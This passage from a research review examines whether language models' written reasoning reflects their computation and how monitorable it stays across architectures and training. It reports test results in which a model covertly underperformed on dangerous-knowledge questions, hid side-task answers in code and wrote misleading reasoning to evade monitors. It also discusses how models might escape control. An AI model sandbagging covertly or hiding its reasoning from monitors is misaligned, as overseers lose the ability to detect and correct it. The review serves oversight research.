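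Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in individual reasoning steps and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. They tested each step twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps changed too. The step's score is the average of the two absolute changes in probability. On MATH, a set of competition problems, about 35 percent of the steps written by Kimi K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60 percent of those written by Qwen3.6-35B.

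Zhao and colleagues call low-scoring reasoning steps decorative, but they scored each step using the answer's probability immediately after it. A calculation that matters only for a later step could therefore score close to zero. Their deletion test is more convincing. One 120-billion-parameter model kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lower-scoring half of its steps.

### Problems where the content matters

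In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) used a task in which every intermediate result is known. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model writes down the new arrangement after each swap. Suppose the first swap gives BACD, and Xin changes the model's text to DACB. If the next swap exchanges the letters in the last two boxes, a model that uses the text will write DABC, while one that tracks the letters internally will write BADC.

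Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters followed the altered text through to the final answer in 97 to nearly 100 percent of cases. Models with 0.6 billion parameters did so in 16 to 18 percent of cases, mostly because they could not do the task reliably. None of the 25 models returned to the correct sequence more than 6 percent of the time, although the prompt still listed all the swaps. Without written steps, even the capable models scored at chance level on problems with four or more swaps.

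This is the clearest evidence of semantic use, because the number of positions stayed the same and the answer changed as expected from the new content. It does not rule out other computation at those positions. The task is also artificial, and Xin turned off Qwen3's long reasoning mode, in which the model might have checked its work.

Differences in task difficulty explain much of the conflict with the 2023 results. Larger models could answer many of Lanham and colleagues' questions without reasoning, so they relied less on the text. The box task is too hard for any of Xin's models to do internally, so the better ones use the text more consistently. This is consistent with the argument that a model has to write out steps it cannot complete in one forward pass. On problems with only two swaps, Qwen3-14B answered up to 58 percent correctly without writing any reasoning, and Xin expects models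 to rely less on short chains as they improve.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern on standard benchmarks. They took problems that a model had solved, corrupted one step, and let it continue. These are the shares of continuations that ended in a wrong answer:

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
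| MMLU (exam questions) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning problems) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Errors spread more often in Gemma's answers on the sets where its ordinary accuracy was lower (it scored 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 percent on the three sets). The differences between sets are probably smaller than in the table, because automatic scoring marked some correct BIG-Bench Hard answers as wrong. When people labelled a random sample of Gemma's continuations, they counted 0, 15 and 24 percent as errors carried through. On multi-step arithmetic, a changed number led to a wrong answer 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent for a misleading sentence.

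### Where difficulty does not settle the question

The DeepSeek model in the table solved only 38.5 percent of the school maths problems, yet errors seldom spread in its reasoning. Jia and Mu think its training to reason made it better at checking its own steps. They also kept only its longer responses, which may have distorted the comparison between tasks. A model can have a low rate of spreading errors because it uses the text carefully or because it ignores the text.

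The explanation based on difficulty fits a planning task less easily. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to estimate when nine models had committed to the right answer, and compared this with when the answer first appeared in the text. Across seven benchmarks, the two signals agreed at 61.9 percent of steps. They tended to agree less on tasks where written reasoning helped more (correlation −0.42). A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 98.3 percent of the problems in ProsQA, which involves planning a route through a graph, but the signals agreed at only 32.9 percent of steps.

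ProsQA strongly influences the correlation, and the measure is crude. It counts the text as having reached the answer once the right answer appears anywhere in it, which could happen while the model is still listing possibilities. Still, the result shows that even when reasoning helps a model a lot, the text may not show when the model settled on its answer.

### Training on reasoning from other problems

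In the experiments described so far, the models had learned from text whose content was mostly relevant. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on written reasoning that was irrelevant to the problem. The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The written reasoning was a log of A*, a search algorithm that always explores next the cell n with the lowest g(n) + h(n), where g is the distance travelled and h estimates the distance left. A program could check every line of such a log.

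One model trained on 500,000 mazes with their solutions and correct logs. A second trained on the same mazes and solutions, but each log came from a different maze. A third trained on solutions without logs. On new mazes of the same kind, the model trained on correct logs solved 79.9 percent, the model trained on swapped logs solved 83.3 percent, and the model trained without logs solved 10.0 percent. The model trained on swapped logs never produced a valid log. On a second type of maze, it solved 89.1 percent, compared with 56.2 percent for the model trained on correct logs.

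When the researchers swapped only some of the logs, accuracy first fell and then recovered as they swapped more. They infer that consistency in the training text matters more than correctness. Reinforcement learning then raised the correct-log model's accuracy on the second type of maze from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid log fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

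*Position* (2025) draws on these experiments to argue against treating such intermediate tokens as thinking. The maze results contradict a simple version of the necessity argument. Models solved far more mazes when they had learned to write a log first, but the log did not have to be about the maze they were solving.

A log from an unrelated maze is close to filler because it carries no information about the current one, so the gain could come from large-scale use of the extra tokens for computation. But the logs also give a model far more text to learn from than solutions alone, which may teach it how grids and paths work. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained with the same number of blank tokens, which would help separate these explanations. *Shape of Thought* proposes that flawed reasoning can be good training data because many of its steps are still valid, but that cannot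 explain why an unrelated log would help solve a particular maze.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to models that learn from human writing. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on the mazes. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), small models trained on school maths kept nearly all their accuracy when researchers shuffled 10 percent of the tokens in part of the training reasoning, although none of the reasoning they produced passed a check. The paper cautions that invalid text does not rule out useful internal reasoning.

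### How readable text could serve as filler

Pfau and colleagues warned that a model could write fluently about one thing while computing another. Choosing the next word takes some of the computation at each position, but the architecture doesn't reserve all of it for that purpose. Within one passage, a model could also write down some results that it needs later and compute others without writing them down.

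Most of the tests above would not reveal this. If a researcher inserts an error into such a passage, the positions are still there and the answer may not change, just as it would not change if the passage were idle. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs to compare the original passage with two alternatives:

1. Delete the passage, which removes its words and its positions.
2. Replace it with fixed filler or unrelated text of the same length, which removes only its words.

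If deleting a passage lowers accuracy but replacing it does not, the model was using the passage's tokens for extra computation. If neither lowers accuracy, the model did not need the passage. If both do, the model probably needed the content, although the replacement text may also have distracted it.

Li and colleagues made nearly this comparison for steps written after a model seemed to have committed to an answer. Replacing such steps with text from elsewhere changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Cutting the reasoning off at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Together with the early stopping and deletion results, this suggests that much of the surplus text written by current open models does not help them reach the answer. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to write about one problem while solving another, and found that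 the written text did not help it solve the second problem.

A more direct test would keep the words and change the activations at their positions, as Brauer and colleagues did with dots. Two questions might both lead a model to begin with "Let me go through this step by step." A researcher could copy the keys and values at that sentence from the first run into the second. Since the words are identical, a shift towards the first question's answer would mean that those positions carry information the text does not contain. The sentence would have to come before any written results, because later positions can also store what the model has already written.

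## Measurements of reasoning without written steps

Altering a model's written reasoning shows whether the model needed the text for a particular problem. To find out how much a model can do with no text at all, researchers forbid written reasoning and give the model problems that take people different amounts of time. The model's no-CoT time horizon is the time a person needs for problems that the model solves half the time under this restriction.

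### How human minutes become a horizon

The method comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for agents working on software tasks, which may reason in text. For the no-CoT version, researchers need a human time for each question and a record of whether the model answered it correctly without reasoning. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

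p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)ᵇ)

Here p(t) is the probability that the model solves a task that takes a person t minutes, and b sets how quickly this probability falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, the probability is ½, so T is the 50 percent horizon.

A September 2026 post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, includes a curve for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with T = 18.7 minutes and b = 0.554. According to this curve, Astra solves 80 percent of tasks that take a person 1.5 minutes, 50 percent of those that take 18.7 minutes and about 26 percent of those that take two hours.

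### An estimate from competition maths

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied this method to easy competition problems. He estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 and found that the horizon had been doubling every nine months.

Opus 4.5, reasoning in text, estimated how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. Greenblatt did not time any people. The problems it put at three to four minutes include counting the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, and finding the area of an isosceles trapezoid with legs of 30 cm, diagonals of 40 cm and a longer base of 50 cm. Answering immediately, with five copies of the problem in the prompt, Opus 4.5 got the trapezoid right and the palindromes wrong. It solved about half of all the problems in that time range.

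Greenblatt considers the estimated times reasonable but would prefer real human data. If Opus 4.5's estimates were all too high by the same factor, the horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the 3.5-minute figure, unless the errors differ between easy and hard problems.

Memorised answers would also inflate the horizon. Greenblatt used the same problems in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* and reports that Opus 4.5's success fell smoothly as estimated difficulty rose, which would be surprising if it had memorised the answers. About 40 problems came from a contest held after the model's training data ended, and he saw no large differences between sources at equal difficulty. He thinks most of the other problems appear somewhere in the training data, but usually without the answer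 beside them. Memorisation could still have affected the estimate, but it probably doesn't explain most of it.

### Fourteen models on 43 benchmarks

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and others, including Greenblatt, June 2026) extended this work beyond maths. The team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. These covered maths, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as steganography and reasoning about scheming.

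The human time for a question is the average time a person takes to answer it with a calculator, paper and pencil but no language model. Some benchmarks already had these times, and the researchers ran small trials to measure them for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of real times.

They also measured difficulty in a way that does not depend on human times. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini attempted each question eight times, and the researchers took the smallest number of reasoning tokens among its correct attempts. They dropped any question that o3-mini never solved. The two scales gave these results, with 95 percent intervals for the doubling times:

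| Scale | GPT-5.5 | Doubling time | Projection for 2028 | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | About 3 minutes | 373 days (167–691) | About 7 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| o3-mini reasoning tokens | About 1,500 | 437 days (341–571) | About 3,700 | About 12,000 |

At the slow end of the interval for human time, the projection for 2030 is almost 10 minutes.

Ward and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with different random samples of benchmarks, questions and model runs. The 95 percent interval for GPT-5.5's horizon runs from 0.84 to 62 minutes, so the three-minute estimate is very rough. The growth rate is more reliable. It stayed about the same when they dropped any single model or used only questions with measured human times, and doubling times for separate subject areas ranged from 246 to 387 days. The interval on the token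 scale is narrower, partly because they did not model the uncertainty in o3-mini's token counts.

According to the token scale, GPT-5.5 can answer, without written reasoning, about half of the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens of reasoning. GPT-5.5 does not necessarily carry out 1,500 tokens' worth of steps internally, because it may recall a fact that o3-mini had to work out or use a shorter method, and some of o3-mini's text may not have contributed to its answer.

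The main figures come mainly from questions with short answers. In a long answer, such as a computer program, the model can use the tokens it has already written as working space. Short answers prevent this, but Ward and colleagues point out that requiring them may be unnatural for models trained to reason at length and may make the estimates too low. They describe their results as a lower bound on hidden reasoning, since a model might also learn to encode reasoning in text that looks innocent.

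Time horizons for agents that can reason in text have grown faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025, and Ward and colleagues cite a figure of 182 days. A horizon that doubles every 182 days grows about 16-fold in two years, compared with about fourfold for one that doubles every 373 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4 because, according to Ward and colleagues, most later progress came from written reasoning. On these figures, what models could do without written reasoning grew, but it shrank as a fraction of what they could do in total. The agent horizons rely on estimates of how long tasks take humans, since METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

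### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about three months after Ward and colleagues published their projections. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated the model's no-CoT horizon on competition maths at 30.9 minutes. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautioned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data.

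*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the researchers who made the June projections, reports Astra's results on 37 of their benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Astra failed so few long tasks that the fitted curve was nearly flat. The curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours on the short-answer benchmarks, with an upper limit far longer than any task in the set.

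To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimated horizon to 18.7 minutes, with an interval from eight minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. If that is right, Astra had already reached roughly the level they had projected for 2030.

A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* objected to the assumed zeros. The commenter thought that Astra might well solve about half of new two-to-four-hour tasks, and that the data support only a horizon "somewhere north of 8 minutes". One of the researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would probably fail long versions of them.

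The post's checks support the commenter's point about the upper limit. When the researchers added only one imaginary two-hour benchmark, the upper limit rose from about an hour to 219 hours, while the lower limit stayed near nine minutes. The curve also fits the assumed scores of zero badly, since it predicts 26 percent success on two-hour tasks.

Raw scores are better evidence that Astra can do more without writing out steps. GPT-5.5 scored 39 percent on competition maths and 1 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, while Astra scored 77 and 55 percent. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score across all 37 was 19.5 percentage points higher. The researchers used a different prompt for Astra, which may account for a small part of the gain.

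A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. These are some of Astra's horizons on individual benchmarks:

| Task | Horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| KenKen number puzzles | 15 seconds | 7–25 seconds |
| Crosswords | 28 seconds | 23–34 seconds |
| Sudoku | 1.5 minutes | 1.3–1.7 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.7 minutes | 2.6 minutes–1.6 hours |
| Competition maths | 24.3 minutes | 17.1–41.2 minutes |
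| Spotting sabotage from an agent's actions | 2.6 hours | 1.7–4.8 hours |

The median over the 16 benchmarks that allowed a reliable fit is two to three minutes. This is too low as a summary because it excludes the benchmarks on which Astra made almost no mistakes. The 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage probably overstates the reasoning involved, because a person may spend much of that time reading a long record, which a transformer can process in parallel.

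### Filler measured in doublings

Greenblatt used the time horizon to compare the effect of extra tokens across models, because a doubling of the horizon might represent similar progress for a weak model and a strong one, while a gain of six percentage points can mean different things. Once a model was capable enough to benefit, repeating the problem multiplied its horizon by about 1.3 (0.4 doublings). The benefit of filler tokens grew more gradually with model capability and levelled off at the same value.

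Filler that lengthens a model's horizon by a factor of 1.3 would add about one minute to a three-minute horizon. That is about 0.4 of a doubling, which equals less than four months of progress at Greenblatt's rate of one doubling every nine months, or about five months at the slower rate that Ward and colleagues found. Filler could therefore give a model the horizon expected a few months later, but by itself it would not turn a three-minute horizon into a 30-minute one.

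Written reasoning adds far more. Opus 4.5 solved over 90 percent of the competition problems when it reasoned in writing, so Greenblatt's set is too easy to measure its 50 percent horizon in that condition.

Filler helped Astra more than it helped Opus 4.5, at least on maths. Counting to 500 raised Astra's accuracy on 897 competition problems from 77.1 to 89.5 percent. These appear to be Greenblatt's problems with a few removed. If so, Astra with filler and no written reasoning did almost as well as Opus 4.5 with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Most of the improvement over Opus 4.5 without filler came from the newer model, which scored 32 points higher when neither model used filler.

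On other tasks, the effect on Astra was small or negative. Filler raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points on a hashing task and up to 3.7 points on graduate-level science questions. On numerical questions about strategic scheming, counting to ten lowered accuracy by 14.2 points and counting to 100 lowered it by 10.4. The post reports these effects only as changes in accuracy, so it is unclear whether the limit of 0.4 doublings still holds for Astra.

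### Whether spare capacity can serve a second aim

A model could use its hidden capacity for something other than the task it appears to be doing. The only evidence of this from filler comes from the odd-product test by Baherwani and colleagues, in which filler helped Opus 4.5 follow the easiest of three extra rules but not the other two.

OpenAI tested longer hidden tasks without filler. It asked Astra and Sol to solve a maths problem secretly while working on a software task and to hide the answer in the code. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions always detected the unrelated maths.

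This is good evidence that Astra could not disguise long reasoning, though the monitor knew what kind of side task to look for. OpenAI also deliberately chose problems that Astra needed to reason about in writing, so the result provides little evidence about secondary aims simple enough to fit within the model's no-CoT horizon.

Another example from the system card comes closer to Pfau and colleagues' worry about readable text that serves as filler. The user asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by a window, and it answered correctly. A monitor would have learned nothing about the question from that text. But answering requires only one fact, so the model may have known it and gained nothing from the extra tokens.

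### Minutes of work and the capacity to plan

Ward and colleagues think three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough for a complex long-term plan to gain power or to collude with other copies of the model. They expect 25 minutes to allow much more subversion.

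That comparison assumes a minute of work on a benchmark resembles a minute of planning. A person may spend time on a question reading, recalling facts, doing arithmetic or working through steps that depend on one another, and some of these are much easier for a transformer than others. Greenblatt's problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so his 3.5-minute figure may partly measure how fast a model can calculate. Ward and colleagues reduce this bias by giving people a calculator, which shortens the time they spend on arithmetic.

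*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) describes a less systematic test that focuses on dependent steps. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor gave his name to a particular city's airport. Different versions identify the city less and less directly:

| How the question identifies the city | Steps to the answer | Astra | Sol |
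|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Einstein's birth city" instead of Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so the exact figures would probably differ for other questions. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions. The author had made up many of the questions, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the difference.

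The author thinks someone who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes, so Astra fails some two-minute questions even though its estimated horizon on maths is about 30 minutes. Astra made no mistakes on a benchmark that requires up to ten lookups in a row, so the number of steps does not fully explain the failures either. A parallel shortcut like the one for following pointers could handle ten lookups in four rounds, but there may be no such shortcut for recalling obscure facts.

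For planning, the number of dependent steps may matter more than how many minutes the task takes. The paper on the multi-hop test offers guesses about how many hops some plans would need. Simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) would take at most three, sandbagging that survives serious attempts to detect it would take more, and escaping from the developer's control would take many. None of these studies measured how many steps such plans need.

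A commenter on the Astra estimate also worried that a model could repeat its hidden reasoning many times during a long task. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens runs 100,000 forward passes, and it could consider at each one whether to do something harmful. But 20 three-minute thoughts do not add up to an hour of planning unless each can build on the last. Without written steps, they can hardly build on each other, because the extra passes add almost no depth. A model could still pursue a plan simple enough to work out again each time from the visible record of its own actions. For a longer plan, it would have to put intermediate results into its text or actions, where a monitor might notice them.

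## Designs and training methods that could move reasoning out of text

An ordinary transformer can pass information from its last layer back to its first only through the tokens it generates, which people can read. Reasoning could move out of the text if designers added another path between those layers, or if people could no longer understand the tokens. Training can also change how much and how freely a model writes without changing its design.

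### Routes back to the first layer

The designs differ in what they pass back and in how many steps they allow before something readable appears. These figures are for a model with 60 layers and count each layer as one step:

| Design | What the model passes back | Longest chain before readable text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fixed filler tokens | Nothing that depends on the question | 60 |
| 100 symbols with no human meaning | One symbol at a time | 6,060 |
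| 100 vectors | Thousands of numbers at a time | 6,060 |
| Four loops through all the layers | Thousands of numbers at every position | 240 |
| Text diffusion with 48 steps | A draft of the text and a vector for each position | 2,880 |

Fixed filler takes the least from a monitor, because it adds room for parallel work but no depth.

In Ramji and colleagues' (2026) "abstract" chain of thought, the model writes symbols with no human meaning and reads them back, so the chain can be as long as in ordinary written reasoning. This is semantic use of tokens, but people can't read the content. A monitor can still store and search the sequence. If there were 64 symbols, for example, a sequence of 100 could carry at most 600 bits. An overseer could try to compile a dictionary by swapping one symbol for another and watching how the answer changes. But the model may not use a symbol the same way in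 every context, so the dictionary might be unreliable.

### Vectors in place of words

Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, also replaced the symbols with vectors. Their model uses the last layer's output vector at one position directly as the input at the next. A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one.

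They trained GPT-2 in stages. The model first learned from written reasoning, then with vectors in place of the first step, then in place of the first two, and so on. They also ran versions with the same staged training but with fixed pause tokens instead of vectors, or with nothing at all in place of the removed steps. This is the accuracy in percent on GSM8K (school maths) and ProsQA (planning a route through a graph):

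| Condition | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, ordinary training | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Staged training, nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Staged training, pause tokens | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Staged training, vectors | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |

Vectors beat pause tokens by ten points on the maths problems, so passing results back helped there. On the planning task, however, nearly all the gain came from the staged training, and the model hardly needed extra positions of any kind. A high score from a model that reasons in vectors therefore does not by itself show that the vectors carry a long chain of thought.

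With this design, the transcript contains nothing between the question and the answer, so a monitor would have to read the activations. Some later designs stay closer to language. *Soft Thinking* (2025), for example, feeds back an average of the vectors for ordinary words, weighted by the probability the model gives each word.

### Running the same layers again

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a recurrent-depth model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two final layers produce the next token. With 32 repetitions, the model has an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of repetitions varied during training, so a user can change it later without retraining the model.

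Looped transformers predate the current debate. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) explains how they work and reviews recent research. 机器之心's Chinese translation of the essay, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, summarises their history from the Universal Transformer of 2018 to ByteDance's Ouro, Google's Mixture-of-Recursions and the open model Nanbeige4.2-3B.

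A looped model still passes information from one token to the next through text and the KV cache, so the number of loops determines how much reasoning a monitor can't see. Two loops roughly double the effective number of layers. With hundreds of loops, a model could work through a long argument before writing a single word.

A looped model runs its extra steps at every position, including filler dots. The looping theorem therefore implies that a row of dots could support step-by-step work that is too long for an ordinary transformer.

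### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model drafts a whole passage at once and then revises it. In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers examined one such model, DiffusionGemma, which shares its basic transformer with the ordinary language model Gemma 4 26B A4B. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe how it produces text:

1. The model processes the prompt once and fills a "canvas" of fixed length with random tokens.
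2. It runs all its layers over the canvas. There is no causal mask, so every position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones.
3. It samples a new token at each position. It keeps the tokens it is fairly sure of and replaces the others with random ones.
4. For each position, it also averages the vectors of all the words in its vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities. It passes these averages to the next step along with the canvas, and repeats steps 2 to 4.

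Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 at some position and "Lyon" 0.3. The canvas can hold only one of the names, but the average is 0.7 times the vector for "Paris" plus 0.3 times the vector for "Lyon", so the next step can still take both names into account. A person reading the canvas cannot see the average.

DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth depends on whether people can interpret what passes between its steps. Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds for a context of 256,000 tokens. The bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B was 21,235. DiffusionGemma's was 28.6 times as high (608,016) if the intermediate states are unreadable, and 1.1 times as high (23,571) if they are readable. The larger figure assumes the maximum of 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to about a third.

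To find out which figure applies, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the averages. They kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3 percent. Either way, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, maths and science. It evidently needs nothing in the vectors beyond a few candidate tokens, at least on those tests.

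They then examined the candidates on 800 prompts from real users. Most of the tokens above the probability threshold were guesses about the final text: the token that ended up at that position, one that ended up nearby, or one with a similar meaning. When they took the top eight tokens regardless of probability, many made no sense. Late in the process, one token often has nearly all the probability, so the other seven are close to arbitrary.

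These results make 1.1 the better estimate for this model, although "most" means that some information may remain unexplained. The finished text is also a poorer record of how the model reached its answer, because the model can revise an earlier word to fit a later one. Engels and colleagues found initial evidence that it sometimes reasons out of order, so a monitor that reads an argument from top to bottom could wrongly assume that the conclusion came last. Even so, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 on a standard set of tests.

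Engels and colleagues warn that other models may differ from DiffusionGemma, which builds its averages from word vectors and so keeps them close to the vocabulary. A design without this constraint, or heavy training on outcomes alone, could make the intermediate states much harder to read.

### Control over written reasoning

Models can also become harder to monitor by getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, measured this control by giving models instructions about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The score, CoT controllability, is the share of cases in which the model's reasoning follows the instruction.

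OpenAI tested how well 13 reasoning models could control their chains of thought on more than 13,000 tasks, and the models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 percent. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 5 percent of the time on instructions like solving a genetics problem without writing "chromosome" in its reasoning. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule, but continued to break it.

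Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one seven-billion-parameter model, the controllability score fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

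They later rose. In Astra's system card, published in September, OpenAI compared models on reasoning of similar length, because longer reasoning is harder to control. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and Astra in 60.9 percent. The UK's AI Security Institute measured 93 percent for Astra and 48 percent for Sol in its own test. Control also increased over the course of Astra's reinforcement learning, the opposite of the pattern in March.

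More control made it easier for Astra to hide deliberate failure. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

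In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. When the prompt did not mention a monitor, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When the prompt mentioned the monitor but did not ask Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught every successful attack.

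Direct pressure on the text is one possible cause of such changes. If graders reward or punish what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write what the graders like. OpenAI tries to avoid this and says it is fairly confident that there was no significant direct pressure in Astra's case. However, OpenAI had earlier disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, in some training runs. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

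### OpenAI's search for the causes

On November 10, 2026, OpenAI published a broader study of what makes models harder to monitor. It examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models, and tracked no-CoT capability and CoT controllability.

Lower perplexity in the base model (the model before any further training) and some architectural changes could let models do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over that reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

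The link with perplexity has the widest consequences because pretraining is designed to lower perplexity. A base model has to predict each token in one forward pass, so better predictors can, unsurprisingly, do more in one pass. A developer could avoid every design in the table above and still see hidden ability rise. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence for the same relationship from several sources and argues that better architectures can add to the effect.

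The March and November findings on reinforcement learning can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The tenfold drop in March came from a small model trained only on maths. The November finding is that reinforcement learning can increase control, so its effect may depend on the model and the training task. The pattern that was reassuring in March therefore does not hold for all models.

### What OpenAI confirmed about Astra

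The public dispute over Astra began on September 1, 2026, two days before the model's release. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. A person with knowledge of Astra's development identified the technique as recurrent depth. According to the article, the reduced visibility was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra, but people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

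Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied about four hours later. He wrote that the depth of the company's current frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that monitorability was getting worse for reasons that did not depend on architecture. He also said the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI referred further questions to his post. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, denied that the company was using "neuralese", which is reasoning in activations instead of readable words.

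Readers can use these statements to bound Astra's total depth, but not to work out how many loops it uses. A model with half as many layers as GPT-4 could run each layer four times and still meet the description. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of steps.

The system card confirmed that a monitor reading only the chain of thought was less effective on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. It remained at greater lengths in two tests, one involving destructive actions and the other checking whether a patient's stated opinion had influenced the model's answer to a health question. In such cases, Astra's text gave a reason that looked independent of the real influence.

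OpenAI also wrote that it was "quite confident" that architectural changes were not responsible for the increase in controllability, which concerns control over the text. It did not make the same claim in the card about Astra's greater ability to work without text, and its November study found that some architectural changes do increase this ability. Pachocki and Tomek Korbak, who was then at OpenAI, made a broader claim in September: that architecture did not explain the overall decline in monitorability.

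### The case against recurrent depth

After the first reports, Greenblatt wrote that Astra's design might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He accepted that the amount of opaque reasoning seemed limited, but he worried most that developers would increase it until models did nearly all their reasoning in activations. Buck Shlegeris similarly noted that once a company has a working recurrent model, it can choose to greatly increase the number of loops.

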